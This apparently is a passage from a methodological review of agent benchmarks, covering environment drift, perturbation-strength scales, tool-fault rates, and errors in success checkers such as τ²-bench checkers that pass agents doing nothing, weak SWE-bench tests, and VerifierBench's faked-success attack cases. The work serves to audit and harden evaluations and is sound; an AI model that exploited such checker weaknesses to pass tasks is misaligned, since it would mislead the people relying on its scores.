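Li and colleagues describe a distance of 0.976 as near-zero overlap between environments, but this figure can only refer to the new tools. Every series starts from the same 51 tools and adds about 11, so two shops with completely different additions would still share 51 of about 73 tools, a distance of about 0.30.

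The baseline also added about 21 tools per series, and larger sets are more likely to overlap. Of its new tools, 39.4% were distinct, compared with 64.5% for ProEvolve. This is about 410 distinct new tools for the baseline and 350 for ProEvolve, so the graph reduced repetition without producing more distinct tools. Part of the reduction may come from the prompts, since ProEvolve assigns the model a topic and has a place to list exclusions, while the baseline received only a general request such as "add a capability".

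Two tools with different names may still do similar things. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) instead compares the sequences of tool calls that tasks require. Its new tasks for τ²-bench required more varied sequences than the original tasks. They were also harder, with scores 5% to 80% lower in relative terms, depending on the agent and the type of task.

ProEvolve controls a task's difficulty through the number and type of steps. An easy task has five or six steps, mostly lookups, and a hard one has eight to ten, with chains of lookups and changes. GPT-5 scored about 80% on easy tasks and 62% on hard ones, where it made nearly twice as many tool calls.

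### When a new version is no longer a variant

The agents' average scores in the shop changed considerably from version to version:

| Agent | Starting shop | After completion | After saturation | After deprecation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

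Li and colleagues treat the differences from the starting shop as measures of separate abilities, such as robustness to the loss of tools. But the edits accumulate, so the last column reflects all three. The tasks are also new in each version. If S(E, T) is an agent's average score on tasks T in environment E, the change from one version to the next is

S(E₁, T₁) − S(E₀, T₀) = [S(E₁, T₀) − S(E₀, T₀)] + [S(E₁, T₁) − S(E₁, T₀)]

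The first bracket is the effect of the new environment on the old tasks, and the second is the difference between the new tasks and the old ones. Suppose an agent scores 60% in the old shop, 55% on the same tasks in the new shop, and 45% on the new tasks. ProEvolve would measure only the total fall of 15 points, of which 5 come from the change to the shop and 10 from the change of tasks.

Changing an environment can make a task impossible. For example, an agent can't complete "Put this shirt in my cart" when the cart is down, so the new shop contains no variant of that task. Even when the old task remains solvable, a shortcut can make it easier, and a higher score then doesn't mean that the agent has become more robust.

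Chance adds to the uncertainty. Li and colleagues report no error bars because they set the temperature to 0, but Bjarnason's team found that agents' results still vary at that setting. A side experiment gives an idea of how much scores vary by chance. Some agents received notes or records from earlier versions of the shop, to see whether outdated experience would mislead them. The starting shop has no earlier version, so the notes should have been empty, yet scores there still differed from those of agents without notes by up to 18 points, and by about 6 on average. Six of the 15 changes between successive versions in the table are smaller than that average, but the falls after deprecation, 32 points for GPT-5 and 25 for Claude, are larger than any of the differences in the starting shop.

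Other systems keep more of the task fixed. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) changes tool descriptions and parameter names and adds similar-looking tools, but keeps the correct action the same, so the modified tasks are clearly variants of the originals.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the tools' code and runs the same 201 tasks before and after the rewrite. Its 11 types of edit come from the version histories of 515 real tool servers, where 54.6% of the original tools had changed or disappeared by the latest version. GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7%. Adding or modifying tools lowered performance the most, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference. This design measures the first bracket, provided that every task is still possible with the rewritten tools.

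*EvoArena* (2026) checks this condition for command-line tasks by requiring a reference solution to pass the tests in each version. The goal stays the same while files, commands and tests change. The tests can become stricter, so a later version may still be harder.

At the other extreme, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) make tasks harder on purpose in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*. Each new task keeps a central requirement of the old one and adds others. Kimi-K2.6 fully completed 89% of the original tasks but only 19% after four rounds of changes. This drop shows that the tasks became harder and is not evidence that the agent is fragile.

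### Quotas for 97 kinds of control

A language model that writes thousands of tasks may repeat a few familiar patterns. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk in *ComponentBench* by first listing 97 types of web control that the tasks had to cover, such as date pickers, sliders and sortable tables. GPT-5.2 Pro then wrote 30 tasks for each type, 2,910 in total, and Claude Code built the web pages.

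For each type of control, the prompt required:

- 10 easy, 10 medium and 10 hard tasks
- at least seven of 24 task templates, such as opening a menu and selecting an item
- at least three tasks with a dark theme and three with compact spacing
- at least four tasks on cluttered pages, and four with several copies of the control where that made sense.

The final counts suggest that the quotas mattered, since the model did little more than the prompt required. The minimum of three tasks per type adds up to 291 each for dark themes and compact spacing, and the benchmark has 310 and 315, respectively. The listed quotas set no minimum for large controls, and only four tasks have them. About 64% of the tasks also use the same simple layout, with the control on an isolated card.

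The quotas apply to one feature at a time, so they don't guarantee particular combinations, such as a dark theme on a cluttered page. In OpenApps, UI-TARS failed mainly when a dark theme was combined with a high screen resolution, and separate quotas could miss a weakness like that.

A person completed every task twice, and the team corrected broken tasks before including them. This was practical because each task took only 4.8 seconds on average. Two more people later completed a sample of 278 tasks and reported no faults, so probably less than about 1% of the tasks are broken.

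The results also suggest that the types of control require different abilities. Agents using a framework with access to the page's code completed 84% of tasks with advanced text editors but 30% of drag-and-drop tasks. With screenshots and a text outline of the page, the same models completed 68% of the text-editor tasks and 72% of the drag-and-drop tasks. If the tasks differed only in difficulty, the framework should have helped with both types or neither.

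Quotas can't remove every kind of repetition. Claude Code built all the pages, so they may share patterns of layout or wording that the quotas don't cover.

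## Setting and measuring the strength of a change

ComponentBench's prompt asks for ten hard tasks, but that request alone doesn't determine how hard they will be. Researchers have tried to control perturbation strength by using numerical scales, by giving a language model graded instructions, and by adjusting a task generator until an agent reaches a chosen success rate. Other systems offer less control. The code-transformation sampler sets each variant's strength partly at random, and Xu and colleagues made one variant per family for AgentPerturb without grading their strength.

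### Adding up rewordings

Gupta gives each reworded task in ReliabilityBench a strength ε between 0 and 1:

ε = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[MRᵢ applied]

MRᵢ is one kind of rewording, such as replacing words with synonyms, and wᵢ is its weight. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the variant uses that kind of rewording and 0 if it doesn't, so ε is the total weight of the kinds of rewording the variant uses.

One of the tasks is "Book a meeting about 'Review' on 2026-01-01 at 09:00." Gupta doesn't publish the weights, so suppose that synonyms and new date formats weigh 0.05 each and an irrelevant sentence weighs 0.1:

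| Variant | Sum of weights | ε |
|---|---|---|
| "Schedule a meeting about 'Review' on January 1, 2026 at 09:00." | 0.05 + 0.05 | 0.1 |
| The same, plus "The office is getting new chairs that week." | 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1 | 0.2 |

The formula assumes that the effects of rewordings add up. With these weights, adding an irrelevant sentence would count as much as using synonyms and changing the date format together, even if the two variants were not equally hard.

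The levels also differ between the paper's definition and its experiment. In the definition, ε = 0.1 includes only synonyms, and paraphrasing starts at 0.3. In the experiment, ε = 0.1 also includes new date formats and reordered conditions, and paraphrasing starts at 0.2. Gupta did not run level 0.3.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pass rate fell from 96.9% at ε = 0 to 88.1% at ε = 0.2. It fell more between 0 and 0.1 than between 0.1 and 0.2.

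### Setting the rate of tool faults

A separate setting, λ, controls how often tools fail:

P(fault | tool call) = f(λ)

The function f stands for a list of preset profiles:

| λ | Tool calls with a fault | Kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5% | Timeouts, slow replies, empty replies |
| 0.2 | 17.5% | Timeouts, temporary rate limits, partial replies, changed formats, stale data |
| 0.3 | 27.5% | Timeouts, lost connections, permanent rate limits, partial replies, changed formats, cascading failures |

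Raising λ therefore changes the kinds of fault as well as their number. An agent can get past a temporary rate limit by waiting and retrying, but a permanent one may block the task.

The same λ is also a bigger obstacle in longer tasks. At λ = 0.2, an agent that makes two tool calls, roughly the average in ReliabilityBench's scheduling tasks, has a 1 − 0.825² = 32% chance of encountering at least one fault. An agent that makes five calls, roughly the average in the travel tasks, has a 62% chance. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), which also applies its fault rate to each step, makes the same point.

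Since ε is a sum of weights and λ stands for a fault rate, 0.2 on one scale need not be as hard as 0.2 on the other. In a separate test with mixed faults at λ = 0.2, agents passed 96.3% of attempts, compared with 88.1% at ε = 0.2. This comparison is rough because half of the rollouts at ε = 0.2 also had tool faults. The main experiment should have given a better comparison, but the drops published for λ (7.5 points for one agent design and 10.0 for the other) are identical to those for ε, which suggests a copying error.

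Different faults at the same λ may also differ in difficulty. Agents passed 79 of 80 attempts (98.8%) when the only faults were timeouts and 75 of 80 (93.8%) when they were rate limits, but this difference could easily be chance.

Robotics provides clearer evidence. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests robot-control models with changes at three preset levels. At the mildest level, one model succeeded in 63% of attempts with a shaking camera but only 1.5% with distracting instructions.

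A scale can also change what it tests from one level to the next. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), four language models lost accuracy gradually up to level 4 and sharply at level 5, where o4-mini scored 65%, against 98% on the unchanged questions. Level 5 contains questions with impossible premises, so the sharp drop doesn't show how stronger versions of the earlier changes would affect accuracy.

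### Four levels of paraphrase

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define strength by the instructions they give to GPT-4o, which rewords the tasks:

| Level | Temperature | Requested changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.7 | Synonyms, formality, active or passive voice |
| Medium | 0.8 | Reordered information, restructured sentences |
| Strong | 0.9 | Conversational rewriting, implicit information, different personas |
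| Naturalistic | 0.9 | Typos, abbreviations, sentence fragments |

A higher temperature adds randomness, so rewordings of the same task differ more from each other, but it doesn't determine how far each one is from the original. The strong and naturalistic levels have the same temperature and differ only in their prompts. These prompts specify different kinds of change, so neither level is a stronger version of the other.

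The naturalistic prompt requires GPT-4o to preserve all the original information. A program then removes formatting artifacts and discards rewordings shorter than ten characters. Neither step checks the meaning, and Rabanser and colleagues describe no other check.

Their own examples show why one is necessary. An original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. One rewording asks directly for the population of Paris, which makes the question easier by removing a step of reasoning. In an airline example, the customer has "3 checked bags", but a strong rewording mentions only "a few bags with me---three total". An agent could reasonably take those for hand luggage and then fail a check of the booking.

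For each model, prompt robustness is the accuracy on reworded tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1:

R = min(Acc_reworded / Acc_original, 1)

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Because of the maximum, chance can lower the average score but not raise it above 1. Even if wording had no effect, an agent with 60% accuracy on 26 tasks could have an expected score as low as 0.96 if it attempted each original task five times and each of its five rewordings once.

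The study covered 15 models, 165 questions from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several models' accuracy dropped markedly on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tools leave few ways to misread a request, whereas a small misunderstanding on GAIA can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search. Changes in meaning could also contribute to the drops, since GAIA accepts only one short answer to each question. The main results use only the naturalistic level, so they don't show whether the strong level is harder than the mild one.

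The same study found that most models coped well with tool faults, and Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that models handle real technical failures better than superficial rewording. But the faults were much rarer than their nominal rate of 20%. When the program selects a call for a fault, it first retries the call itself, up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent receives an error only if all three retries fail:

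0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

About 2.1% of calls in this study return a lasting fault, compared with 17.5% in ReliabilityBench at λ = 0.2. Over ten calls, the chance of at least one such fault is 19% in this study and 85% in ReliabilityBench. The high scores for fault robustness may partly reflect this low fault rate.

### Tuning a generator to a success rate

Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Benchmark Design*, define strength by its effect on an agent. Their system, BeTaL, looks for generator settings at which a chosen agent succeeds at a target rate, such as 50%. Each round works as follows:

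1. A language model, called the designer, reads a description of the generator, the target rate and a summary of earlier rounds, then proposes settings.
2. If a value is still outside its allowed range after repeated proposals, a program moves it back inside.
3. The generator makes a small set of tasks with these settings.
4. The agent attempts them.
5. A program calculates the gap |ρ̂ − ρ| between the agent's success rate ρ̂ and the target ρ, and adds the result to the summary.

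After ten rounds, BeTaL returns the settings with the smallest gap.

One of its generators makes airline tasks for τ-bench. The designer sets the number of actions (1 to 6), passengers (1 to 3) and bags (0 to 3). The designer also chooses whether flights must be direct, whether the trip includes a return, which cabins are allowed, whether the customer wants insurance, and whether to look for the cheapest flight, the earliest arrival or both. These settings give 5,184 combinations. The generator draws a random sequence of actions and writes a matching customer request. The checker compares the agent's final database with the one those actions produce, so new settings don't require a new checker.

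An invented search for a 50% success rate, with 30 tasks per round, might begin like this:

| Round | Actions | Passengers | Flights | Success | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Direct | 22/30 = 73% | 23 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Connections allowed | 12/30 = 40% | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | Connections allowed | 16/30 = 53% | 3 |

Dsouza and colleagues used o4-mini as the agent, with targets of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. They then generated 50 new airline tasks with the best settings for each target. The average gaps, in percentage points, were:

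| Designer | Best round of the search | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 3.9 | 10.3 |
| None (random search that reuses good settings) | 18.3 | 21.3 |

The gaps grow on new tasks because the search keeps the luckiest of ten noisy rounds. With 30 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, one round has a standard error of 9.1 points, so a gap of 3 points may be luck. Chance also affects the final test, where even perfect settings would show an average gap of about 4.7 points on 50 new tasks. The result for Opus is close to that.

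The benefit of repeated feedback is less certain. In a comparison without feedback, Opus proposed several settings and the researchers kept the one that worked best in a short trial. The gap on new tasks was then 10.0 points, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

A generator also can't produce tasks outside its range of difficulty. On the airline tasks, the gaps were largest at the 90% target, probably because even the simplest bookings were too hard for o4-mini. When Opus also designed the list of settings, the gaps at the two easiest targets reached 24.4 and 23.3 points.

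A success rate depends on the agent as well as the tasks. Suppose o4-mini handles extra passengers well but often fails on return flights, and another agent has the opposite weakness. Adding a return flight would then be a large change for o4-mini and a small one for the other agent, so no single ranking of the settings by difficulty would hold for both. The target rate also isn't a finding about o4-mini, because the search selected tasks that would produce it.

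Dsouza and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the tasks. Their success rates were similar to o4-mini's on the airline tasks but differed more on arithmetic and spatial puzzles. A much stronger agent might solve the tasks easily at all four levels, which would require a new search.

A low success rate can also come from unfair tasks. The designer's prompt mentions that insurance "can add goal ambiguity", and a customer who wants both the cheapest flight and the earliest arrival may be asking for two different flights. BeTaL measures only how often the agent fails, so it would count an ambiguous request as a hard one.

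### Faults between the agent and its environment

Another way to set strength is to alter the messages between an agent and its environment. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) sends an agent's web traffic through a proxy, a program that receives each request and reply and can change them. The user chooses the type of failure and when it happens. For example, the proxy could return a server error the first time the agent opens the order page, every third time, or at a fixed number of random moments during the task.

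The number of such faults is easy to control because all the traffic passes through one program, which can count the messages and alter only the chosen ones. Fixing the number of faults per task also keeps longer tasks from encountering more of them. The website's code, its database and the success checker stay the same.

An agent using GPT-4o completed 12.4% of 660 WebArena tasks with the proxy running but no faults. Its success rate fell to 3.7% with network errors and 5.3% with server errors. Instructing the agent to refresh the page after an error raised these rates to 7.1% and 9.0%, so the effect of the same faults depends on how the agent responds.

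The effect of a delay also depends on the website. Delaying five script files per task made little difference on live sites, which load many scripts, but did more harm on synthetic sites, which load few. The program that operates the browser matters too. Agents using Playwright did notably worse with delays of more than five seconds, while an agent using Selenium did worse only with delays of more than 30 seconds.

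*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) places a similar program, called a wrapper, between AndroidWorld's emulator and the agent. The wrapper can change the display, drop or delay the agent's actions, and interrupt the agent with pop-ups. Many of the 24 kinds of change have numerical settings. By default, for example, large text is 1.35 times the normal size, and the change that drops actions does so 8% of the time. The tasks and checkers are AndroidWorld's.

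Each of the 116 tasks had one kind of change, and the success rates of eight agents fell by 13 to 36 percentage points. The results for each kind of change are less reliable because they come from fewer tasks. Message notifications, for example, lowered the average success rate of six agents from 73% to 13%, but apparently on only five tasks. Liu and colleagues report results for only one strength of each change, so they don't show how success falls as, say, the text gets larger.

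A wrapper can also change the format of an agent's tools. In the τ-bench tests by Rabanser and colleagues, one version renames the parameter `reservation_id` to `reservationId` and displays 14:00 as 2:00 PM. When the agent calls a tool, the wrapper restores the original parameter name, so the airline database works as before.

A proxy can't make changes that require new data or new functions. It could add 47 names to a page that lists three contacts, but a payment to one of the added people would fail because the database doesn't contain that person. It also can't change the correct outcome without a matching change to the checker. WAREX works only with benchmarks that run over a network, and the agent's computer must trust the proxy's security certificate.

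A change can make the test unfair even if the checker stays the same. If every page returns a network error, no agent can finish the task. An error can also hide an action that succeeded. Suppose the server records a $50 payment but the proxy replaces the confirmation with an error. An agent that tries again pays twice, and a check for one payment fails. The agent should have looked at the payment history first, but it can do so only if that page still works. ReliabilityBench's timeouts avoid this problem because the program returns the error without running the tool. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) separates faults that alter a server's reply from timing faults that occur before the call reaches the server or replace the call.

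Fixing the seed makes a schedule of faults repeatable, but two agents may be doing different things when, say, the third call fails. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reduces this problem by recording every tool reply in a normal run, then repeating the run with one reply altered. Calls that match the recording receive the recorded replies, and once the agent takes a different path, its calls go to the real tools. A developer can then test a fix against the same fault.

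### Comparing the scales

These scales measure different things, so even a precise setting leaves something open:

| Scale | What the setting fixes | What can differ at the same setting |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Total weight of the rewordings | Which rewordings, and how much each one matters |
| λ | Share of tool calls with a fault | Number of faults per task, and how serious they are |
| Paraphrase level | Prompt and temperature | Wording, and sometimes meaning |
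| Target success rate | How often one agent should succeed | Why it fails, and how other agents do |
| Text size | Size of the letters | Whether a needed button moves or leaves the screen |

Text size and the number of faults are easier to reproduce exactly than the other scales, because another researcher doesn't need to know hidden weights or run a particular language model. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) measures the strength of changes to questions and reasoning steps after they are made, on a scale that it compares with human judgments. By this measure, most of the changes in earlier studies were weak. If agents have so far faced only weak rewordings, a small drop in their scores is poor evidence that they are robust.

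The most informative design would set a reproducible quantity at several levels and measure several agents' success at each one. This takes many rollouts. With one attempt at each of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, the difference between two levels has a standard error of up to 6.6 points, so a real drop of five points could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the standard error to two points could take about 11 attempts per task, or roughly 1,280 rollouts for each agent at each level.

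## Errors in success checkers and how to find them

Even a well-measured drop in score from canonical tasks to their variants doesn't always come from the agent. If the success checker makes more mistakes on the variants, the score can fall although the agent does equally well on both.

### A drop without a weaker agent

Suppose an agent truly completes a share p of its tasks. The checker wrongly fails a share a of the successful attempts (false negatives) and wrongly passes a share b of the unsuccessful ones (false positives). The observed success rate is

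p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Some variants may also be unsolvable. If their share is u, and the checker wrongly passes a share b of attempts at them too, the observed rate becomes

(1 − u)[p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b] + ub

The following example uses p = 0.60 and b = 0.02 throughout:

| Tasks | a | u | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0.01 | 0 | 60.2% |
| Variants | 0.08 | 0 | 56.0% |
| Variants, some unsolvable | 0.08 | 0.05 | 53.3% |

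The extra false negatives lower the score by 4.2 points, and the unsolvable variants bring the total drop to 6.9 points, slightly more than the average drop on RealSWE. Running more rollouts would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

When checkers reject a larger share of correct solutions (a), an agent's measured success rate falls by that increase times its true success rate (p), so better agents lose more points. With the same checkers, an agent that truly completes 90% of its tasks would lose 6.3 points and one that completes 20% would lose 1.4. A reader could easily mistake this difference for evidence that stronger agents are more fragile.

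False positives have the opposite effect. The first formula can be rewritten as b + p(1 − a − b), so when p falls, the score falls by 1 − a − b times as much. If a checker passes 30% of wrong attempts and makes no other mistakes, a real loss of ten points lowers the score by only seven.

The error rates in the table are realistic. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five web and desktop benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 16 of them (10.7%) the agent had succeeded and the checker was wrong, and in another seven (4.7%) the task was broken. These percentages are shares of recorded failures, not values of a. But if an agent had a recorded success rate of 60% with no false positives, and 10.7% of its recorded failures were actually successes, those would make up 4.3% of all its attempts, and a would be 4.3/64.3, or about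 7%.

Errors varied with the type of checker. WebArena, which often compares the agent's answer with stored text, had wrongly failed 5 of 23 attempts, including one that correctly listed five book recommendations. WorkArena checks database records, and the reviewers found no wrong verdicts in 24 attempts, though with so small a sample the true error rate could be as high as about 12%. One OSWorld task involved the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery. All 150 attempts had been recorded as failures, so the audit can't show how often checkers wrongly pass an attempt.

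### Four tests with known answers

A benchmark maker can find many of these errors before running any agent, by giving the checker attempts whose correct verdict is already known. For the variant "Send $200 to Bob", they could be:

| Attempt | Example | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pay Bob $200 from the home screen | Pass | The variant is unsolvable or the checker is too strict |
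| Untouched environment | Do nothing | Fail | The initial state already satisfies the checker |
| Different valid solution | Read the payment history, then pay Bob $200 from his profile | Pass | The checker accepts only one route |
| Deliberately wrong solution | Pay Bob $20 | Fail | The checker is too lenient |

τ²-bench runs the first test when it composes a task, and DigiWorld's triviality filter is the second. AgentPerturb's auditor instead reads a variant to judge whether it is solvable.

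Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, ran all four tests on the official checkers of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. They used a program to generate the attempts from each task's reference actions. Removing one action or changing one value to a neighbouring one gave a wrong solution, called a near-miss. Adding something harmless, such as an extra lookup, gave a different valid solution.

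The checkers for 89 tasks got every verdict right. The checkers for another 33 each accepted at least one near-miss, and on average caught only 53% of the near-misses. In the other 24 tasks, all from the airline domain, the correct behaviour is to leave the database unchanged. For 23 of them the checker tests nothing else, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. Zhu and colleagues had found the same weakness in the older τ-bench. Running only the reference solutions would not have revealed any of these flaws.

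No checker rejected a valid solution that differed by an extra lookup, but that is an easy test. A solution someone built without looking at the checker is a harder one. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can get published research software running, validated each of its 51 checkers with an independently built reference deployment. Its checkers also look for results in more than one place.

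The reference solution can fail for reasons unrelated to the checker's logic. Zhang's team tried 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In their set-up, 22 reference scripts failed their tasks' tests, ten gave no verdict and one environment didn't build. They excluded all 33 tasks, since agents would have failed them regardless of ability. They also ran each SWE-bench test suite three times and dropped two tasks whose verdicts changed between identical runs.

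The tests should go through the same program that will later score the agents, because a checker can work correctly in one program and fail in another. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes an example from τ-bench. To work out the correct final state, τ-bench's checker resets the database and carries out the reference actions, but it never restores what the agent left behind. This does no harm in τ-bench's own program, which uses the first verdict and doesn't read the database again. Chen's program called the checker again after each session, when the database already contained the reference solution instead of the agent's result.

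As a result, 4,194 of 4,320 attempts appeared to have the right final database. Replaying the agents' actions on clean databases reduced that number to 2,883. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent came first because the error had helped some agents more than others. Scoring an untouched environment with the full program would have exposed the error, because the environment would have passed.

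### Can language models write the checkers?

Most generators reuse or adapt the canonical task's checker, which limits how far a variant can depart from the original. A language model that could write a reliable checker for each new task would remove that limit. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing such checkers. Each model receives the instruction and environment an agent would get, but no reference solution, and writes a program that returns pass or fail.

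The 222 tasks come from six benchmarks and cover tool calls, changes to an app's data, and code repairs. Yin's team ran each checker on hidden test cases in four groups:

| Group | Correct verdict | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | Pass | 222 |
| Valid variants, with different formatting or a different method | Pass | 1,344 |
| Ordinary errors, such as unfinished work or one wrong value | Fail | 2,629 |
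| Attacks, such as faked signs of success | Fail | 798 |

Every model was better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting valid ones. Acceptance of valid solutions ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, and rejection of wrong ones from 79.2% to 96.3%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% |
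| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 10.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% |

GPT-6-astra had the highest combined score. With its error rates, an agent that actually completes 60% of its tasks would score 0.60 × 0.674 + 0.40 × 0.054, or about 43%. Real agents' solutions may be easier or harder to judge than the constructed ones, but at these rates a comparison between hand-written canonical checkers and model-written variant checkers would be unreliable.

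Averaged over the models, checkers accepted 79.2% of valid solutions for tool calls, but only 40.2% for code and 27.7% for changes to an app's data. The last type of task is the closest to the phone and office tasks that many variant generators produce.

However, most false rejections come from a minority of checkers that reject everything. In a separate batch of 222 checkers by GPT-6-astra, 75 rejected every solution, which accounted for 551 of the 587 false rejections. The other 147 checkers rejected only 36 of the remaining 1,015 valid solutions, or 3.5%. Running each checker on one known reference solution would have identified all 75 bad checkers. Discarding them would cut the false-negative rate from 37% to 3.5%, but would also remove a third of the tasks. The false-positive rate would rise from 5% to about 7.5%, because the discarded checkers never accept a wrong solution.

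The headline figures understate how useful model-written checkers are for variants. VerifierBench withholds the reference solution to imitate tasks that come without one, but people who make variants often have one to start from.

The models also tested their own checkers while writing them, but many of those tests shared the checker's mistake. For a bug in the web framework Django, GPT-6-astra wrote a checker that rejected changes to any file called `__init__.py`. The task didn't forbid such changes, and all four valid solutions made one. The model's own test solution edited `query.py`, so the test passed and didn't reveal the mistake. In a banking task, its checker rejected all nine valid solutions because they used a harmless lookup tool that was missing from the checker's list of permitted tools. The model submitted this checker without ever getting a complete valid solution to pass.

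Zhang and colleagues found the same strictness. Their system gives the model a list of the evidence the checker will receive and rules for writing the checker. Its checkers agreed with the official verdicts better than those from seven ordinary coding-agent programs, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench.

To trust their results, Yin's team had to audit both the six benchmarks' checkers and the test cases. One method was mutation testing, in which they removed or loosened one condition in a checker and required the verdict on at least one test case to change. If no verdict changed, the test cases could not expose a checker that lacked the condition. All 222 tasks passed this test, but the wider audit had already removed 45 others. Of these, 37 came from Terminal-Bench, including 35 for which the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes.

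### Freezing the expected values

Composing tasks can leave outdated values in a checker. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) joins short desktop tasks into long workflows by making the result of one task an input to the next. The second task's instruction originally stated that input, and its checker may still expect the original value.

As an invented example, one task asks how much the user spent at restaurants last month, and another says to email an accountant a claim for $85. The composed task is to email the accountant a claim for last month's restaurant spending, which is $112. The table compares three possible checkers:

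| Condition in the checker | Agent claims $112 | Agent miscalculates and claims $70 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is $85 (leftover value) | Wrongly fails | Fails |
| The claim equals the total found during the run | Passes | Wrongly passes |
| The claim is $112 (frozen value) | Passes | Fails |

The second condition tests only whether the agent is consistent with itself. This is a common problem. Of the 135 source tasks that Hu's team could use, 76 had final checkers that referred only to values computed during the run.

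Their remedy is verifier freezing. A program first replaces leftover values with parameters and drops any final condition that still depends on them. It then carries out the workflow correctly and records every intermediate value. It sets all intermediate values in the checker to the recorded ones, so that only the final outputs come from the run under test. Finally, it repeats the workflow from a fresh copy of the environment and keeps the task only if the frozen checker passes.

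Hu and colleagues then apply mutation testing to the workflow instead of the checker. A program changes one intermediate value, for example by moving a date by a week or leaving a fee out of an amount, and reruns the remaining steps. The mutation counts as caught if a later step's check or the final checker fails, or if the final outputs or stored data differ from the correct run's. A task stays in the benchmark if at least half of its mutations are caught.

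Of 417 candidate tasks tested with 17,857 mutations, 327 were kept. On the median task, the checker caught 64% of the mutations. Without freezing and the direct comparison with the correct run, the median would have been zero and only three tasks would have been kept.

The 64% says less about the checkers than it seems to. This is how the mutations came to light:

| Result | Mutations |
|---|---|
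| A check on a later step failed | 4,711 |
| The final checker failed | 823 |
| Only the comparison with the correct run showed a difference | 6,394 |
| No difference | 5,929 |

Mutations in the last row left the outcome correct, so a good checker should have passed them. For example, raising one price may not change which product is cheapest. Of the 11,928 mutations with a visible effect, the checks detected 46%. The direct comparison detected the rest, but it could also reject an agent that reached an acceptable result in a different form.

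The mutation test also doesn't include any alternative valid solutions. Freezing makes a checker stricter, so frozen checkers need to be tested on such solutions more than most. If the user could reasonably count a café as a restaurant, a checker that accepts only the frozen total of $112 would wrongly fail an agent that included the café.

### Half of SWE-bench Verified's tests were too weak

Variants of coding tasks inherit the canonical task's tests, which usually come from the developers who fixed the original bug. They wrote the tests to confirm that their own fix worked, not to distinguish every correct fix from every wrong one. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much these tests miss.

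In one Django task, the agent has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The gold patch converts the password to text. The original test uses only the password `'secret'`, which is already text, so 25 agent patches without the conversion passed. They fail a new test that uses a number as the password.

Yu's team generated new tests with GPT-5 in two stages:

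1. The model writes tests from the bug report and the gold patch, then loosens any that demand incidental details of that patch. A program finds the nearby lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and the model adds tests for lines that no test has run.
2. The model writes mutant patches, which look plausible and pass the original tests but contain a subtle error. Three models vote on whether each one is really wrong. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests as well, the model writes another test to reject it. If a correct one fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

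Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 patches by 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%). They rejected at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks, compared with 198 after the first stage alone. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The work cost about $5 per strengthened task. Yu and colleagues also strengthened 97 of a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, so harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests.

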